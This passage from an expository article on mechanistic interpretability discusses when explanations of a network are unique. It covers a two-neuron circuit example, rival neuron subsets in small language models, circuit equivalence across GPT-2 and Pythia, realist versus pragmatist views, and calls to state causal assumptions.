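- the error measure, which compares the explanation's answer with the network's.

An explanation e has an expected error of

L(e) = average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the error measure. The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has the lowest possible L, ignoring differences that the researcher has agreed don't matter, such as the names of variables. More data gives a more precise estimate of L for each explanation. If two explanations have exactly the same L, no amount of data will separate them.

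The paper illustrates this with a network that has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. There are four possible circuits. To test one, the researcher sets the neurons outside it to zero and compares its output with the full network's. The error rates below assume that X is 1 half the time:

| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
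|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs, and would still match it after a million more. Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever X is. The circuit with only B is unaffected by that change and still outputs 0 when X is 0, so a single such run rejects it. Setting B to 1 rejects the circuit with only A in the same way.

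Adding queries can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it. This is the main reason to prefer interchange interventions to faithfulness scores. Interchange interventions don't always separate rival explanations, since both XOR algorithms had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. In a large network, it is also hard to know which interventions would separate the rivals, especially if a backup route is active only on some inputs.

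The other option is to admit fewer explanations. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an algorithm can recover a causal abstraction, up to trivial differences, if the system's causal graph has a certain low-rank structure. Roughly, its many variables must affect each other through a few shared factors. The uniqueness of the recovered abstraction depends on that assumption, so a researcher would need evidence that the network has this structure.

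### Rivals in language models

Yavuz also found rival explanations in language models, though tiny networks might have unusually many. Yavuz started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz tested whether such a group is the only one that works.

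The experiments used three models with one to two billion parameters and questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone, whose answer in this example is "France", and measured whether the model came to prefer that answer to the right one. It did in 28 of 32 cases, and never with random neurons. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the preference.

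A researcher who had found only one of those subsets could have called it "the neurons that store the first step", although other subsets fit that description equally well. Such alternatives existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model had low confidence in its answer and 4 of 13 where it had high confidence, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high after seeing some of the data. Copying activations from an unrelated question also made the right answer much less likely, so part of the effect comes from disruption rather than from information about the first step.

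Two circuits with different parts can reflect the same mechanism, so they aren't always rival explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying an earlier token. The circuits for common and rare tokens differed, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between common and rare tokens also worked.

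The researchers checked that their tests could detect a difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The tests detected this difference. This makes the null result in the Pythia models more convincing, although the tests could have missed small differences or specialization within a component.

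Mahale, by contrast, found that circuits for the indirect-object task tended to fail on different prompts, so they were not interchangeable. Mahale varied the discovery method, the ablation and the score, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a single method and mainly varied the input tokens. Researchers should therefore test each circuit on the other's inputs and compare their mistakes before treating the two as rivals.

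### When two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva accept that one network can have many interpretations and compare whole families of networks instead. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their similarity test approximates this equivalence and gives a score of 1 if it can't distinguish the two networks.

Sun and Toneva applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to Pythia-2.8B.

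That would save a lot of work, but the evidence for it is limited. Models in one family also share training data and a basic design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A better test would compare two models from the same family that solve the task differently. The earlier results on networks built to run specific programs are stronger evidence because the researchers knew the right answer.

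They also prove that similar representations limit how different two interpretations can be. The limit is loose if an interpretation is so abstract that very different networks count as implementing it. For example, almost any two successful networks would count as equivalent under a description as vague as "the model finds the right name".

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm, and they want to know which one. Non-uniqueness is a serious problem for them because they can't identify that algorithm from evidence that fits several equally well. They need either interventions that distinguish between the candidates or a good argument that the candidates are the same algorithm described differently.

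For pragmatists, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view, and Méloux and colleagues suggest stating such practical goals explicitly. Two explanations that always lead to the same decisions can both be acceptable, but rivals that tie on one test may lead to different decisions later. In the network with two neurons, the circuit with only A predicts every ordinary output. An engineer who relied on it to switch the behavior off would delete A, and nothing would change. A pragmatist therefore needs to test the kinds of intervention that people will make.

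Others choose the simplest explanation that fits. *Evaluating Explanations*, for example, develops criteria of this kind for interpretability. Simplicity is a reasonable guide for choosing which explanation to test first, and it helps exclude programs with needless exceptions. But it doesn't distinguish the circuit with only A from the circuit with only B, because the two neurons play identical roles. It also favors both of these circuits over the one that contains A and B, which is the only one consistent with the interventions. For the same reason, it would favor P over the "if-else" program for Gemma's apostrophe head. Researchers should therefore use simplicity to break ties only after they have looked for tests that would separate the explanations.

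The claim that H follows P's steps is a realist claim, so it requires evidence against other algorithms. Someone who only wants to predict H's output can accept several programs, as long as they give the same outputs for the inputs and interventions that matter. In both cases, if several explanations remain, the researcher should report all of them or describe what they have in common.

### Stating the assumptions

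Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often treat validation as if it were identification. Validation shows that an intervention had the predicted effect, while identification requires reasons why that effect supports one mechanism rather than another. For example, activation patching can change an answer by activating a route that the network doesn't normally use, so a causal claim based on patching assumes that this didn't happen.

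They looked for such assumptions in ten well-known papers, and none had a section listing them. Five papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating the two, three did so partly, and two kept the score and the claim separate. Those last two papers were mainly about how validation can fail.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person rated them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. A larger audit, in which two people rated 30 papers, again found no section on assumptions. But the raters saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, so they would probably have found no such section even if many papers had one. They often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26). The argument for disclosure is convincing without these figures, because the same validation score can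 fit several mechanisms.

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would follow if an assumption failed. They acknowledge that such lists could become a formality. The assumptions need to be specific enough to check. For example, a researcher who replaces H with P could state the assumption that no other head compensates for what P leaves out, then check it by repeating the test with the likely backup heads removed. If P then fails, the researcher can claim only that the network can do without H on these prompts.
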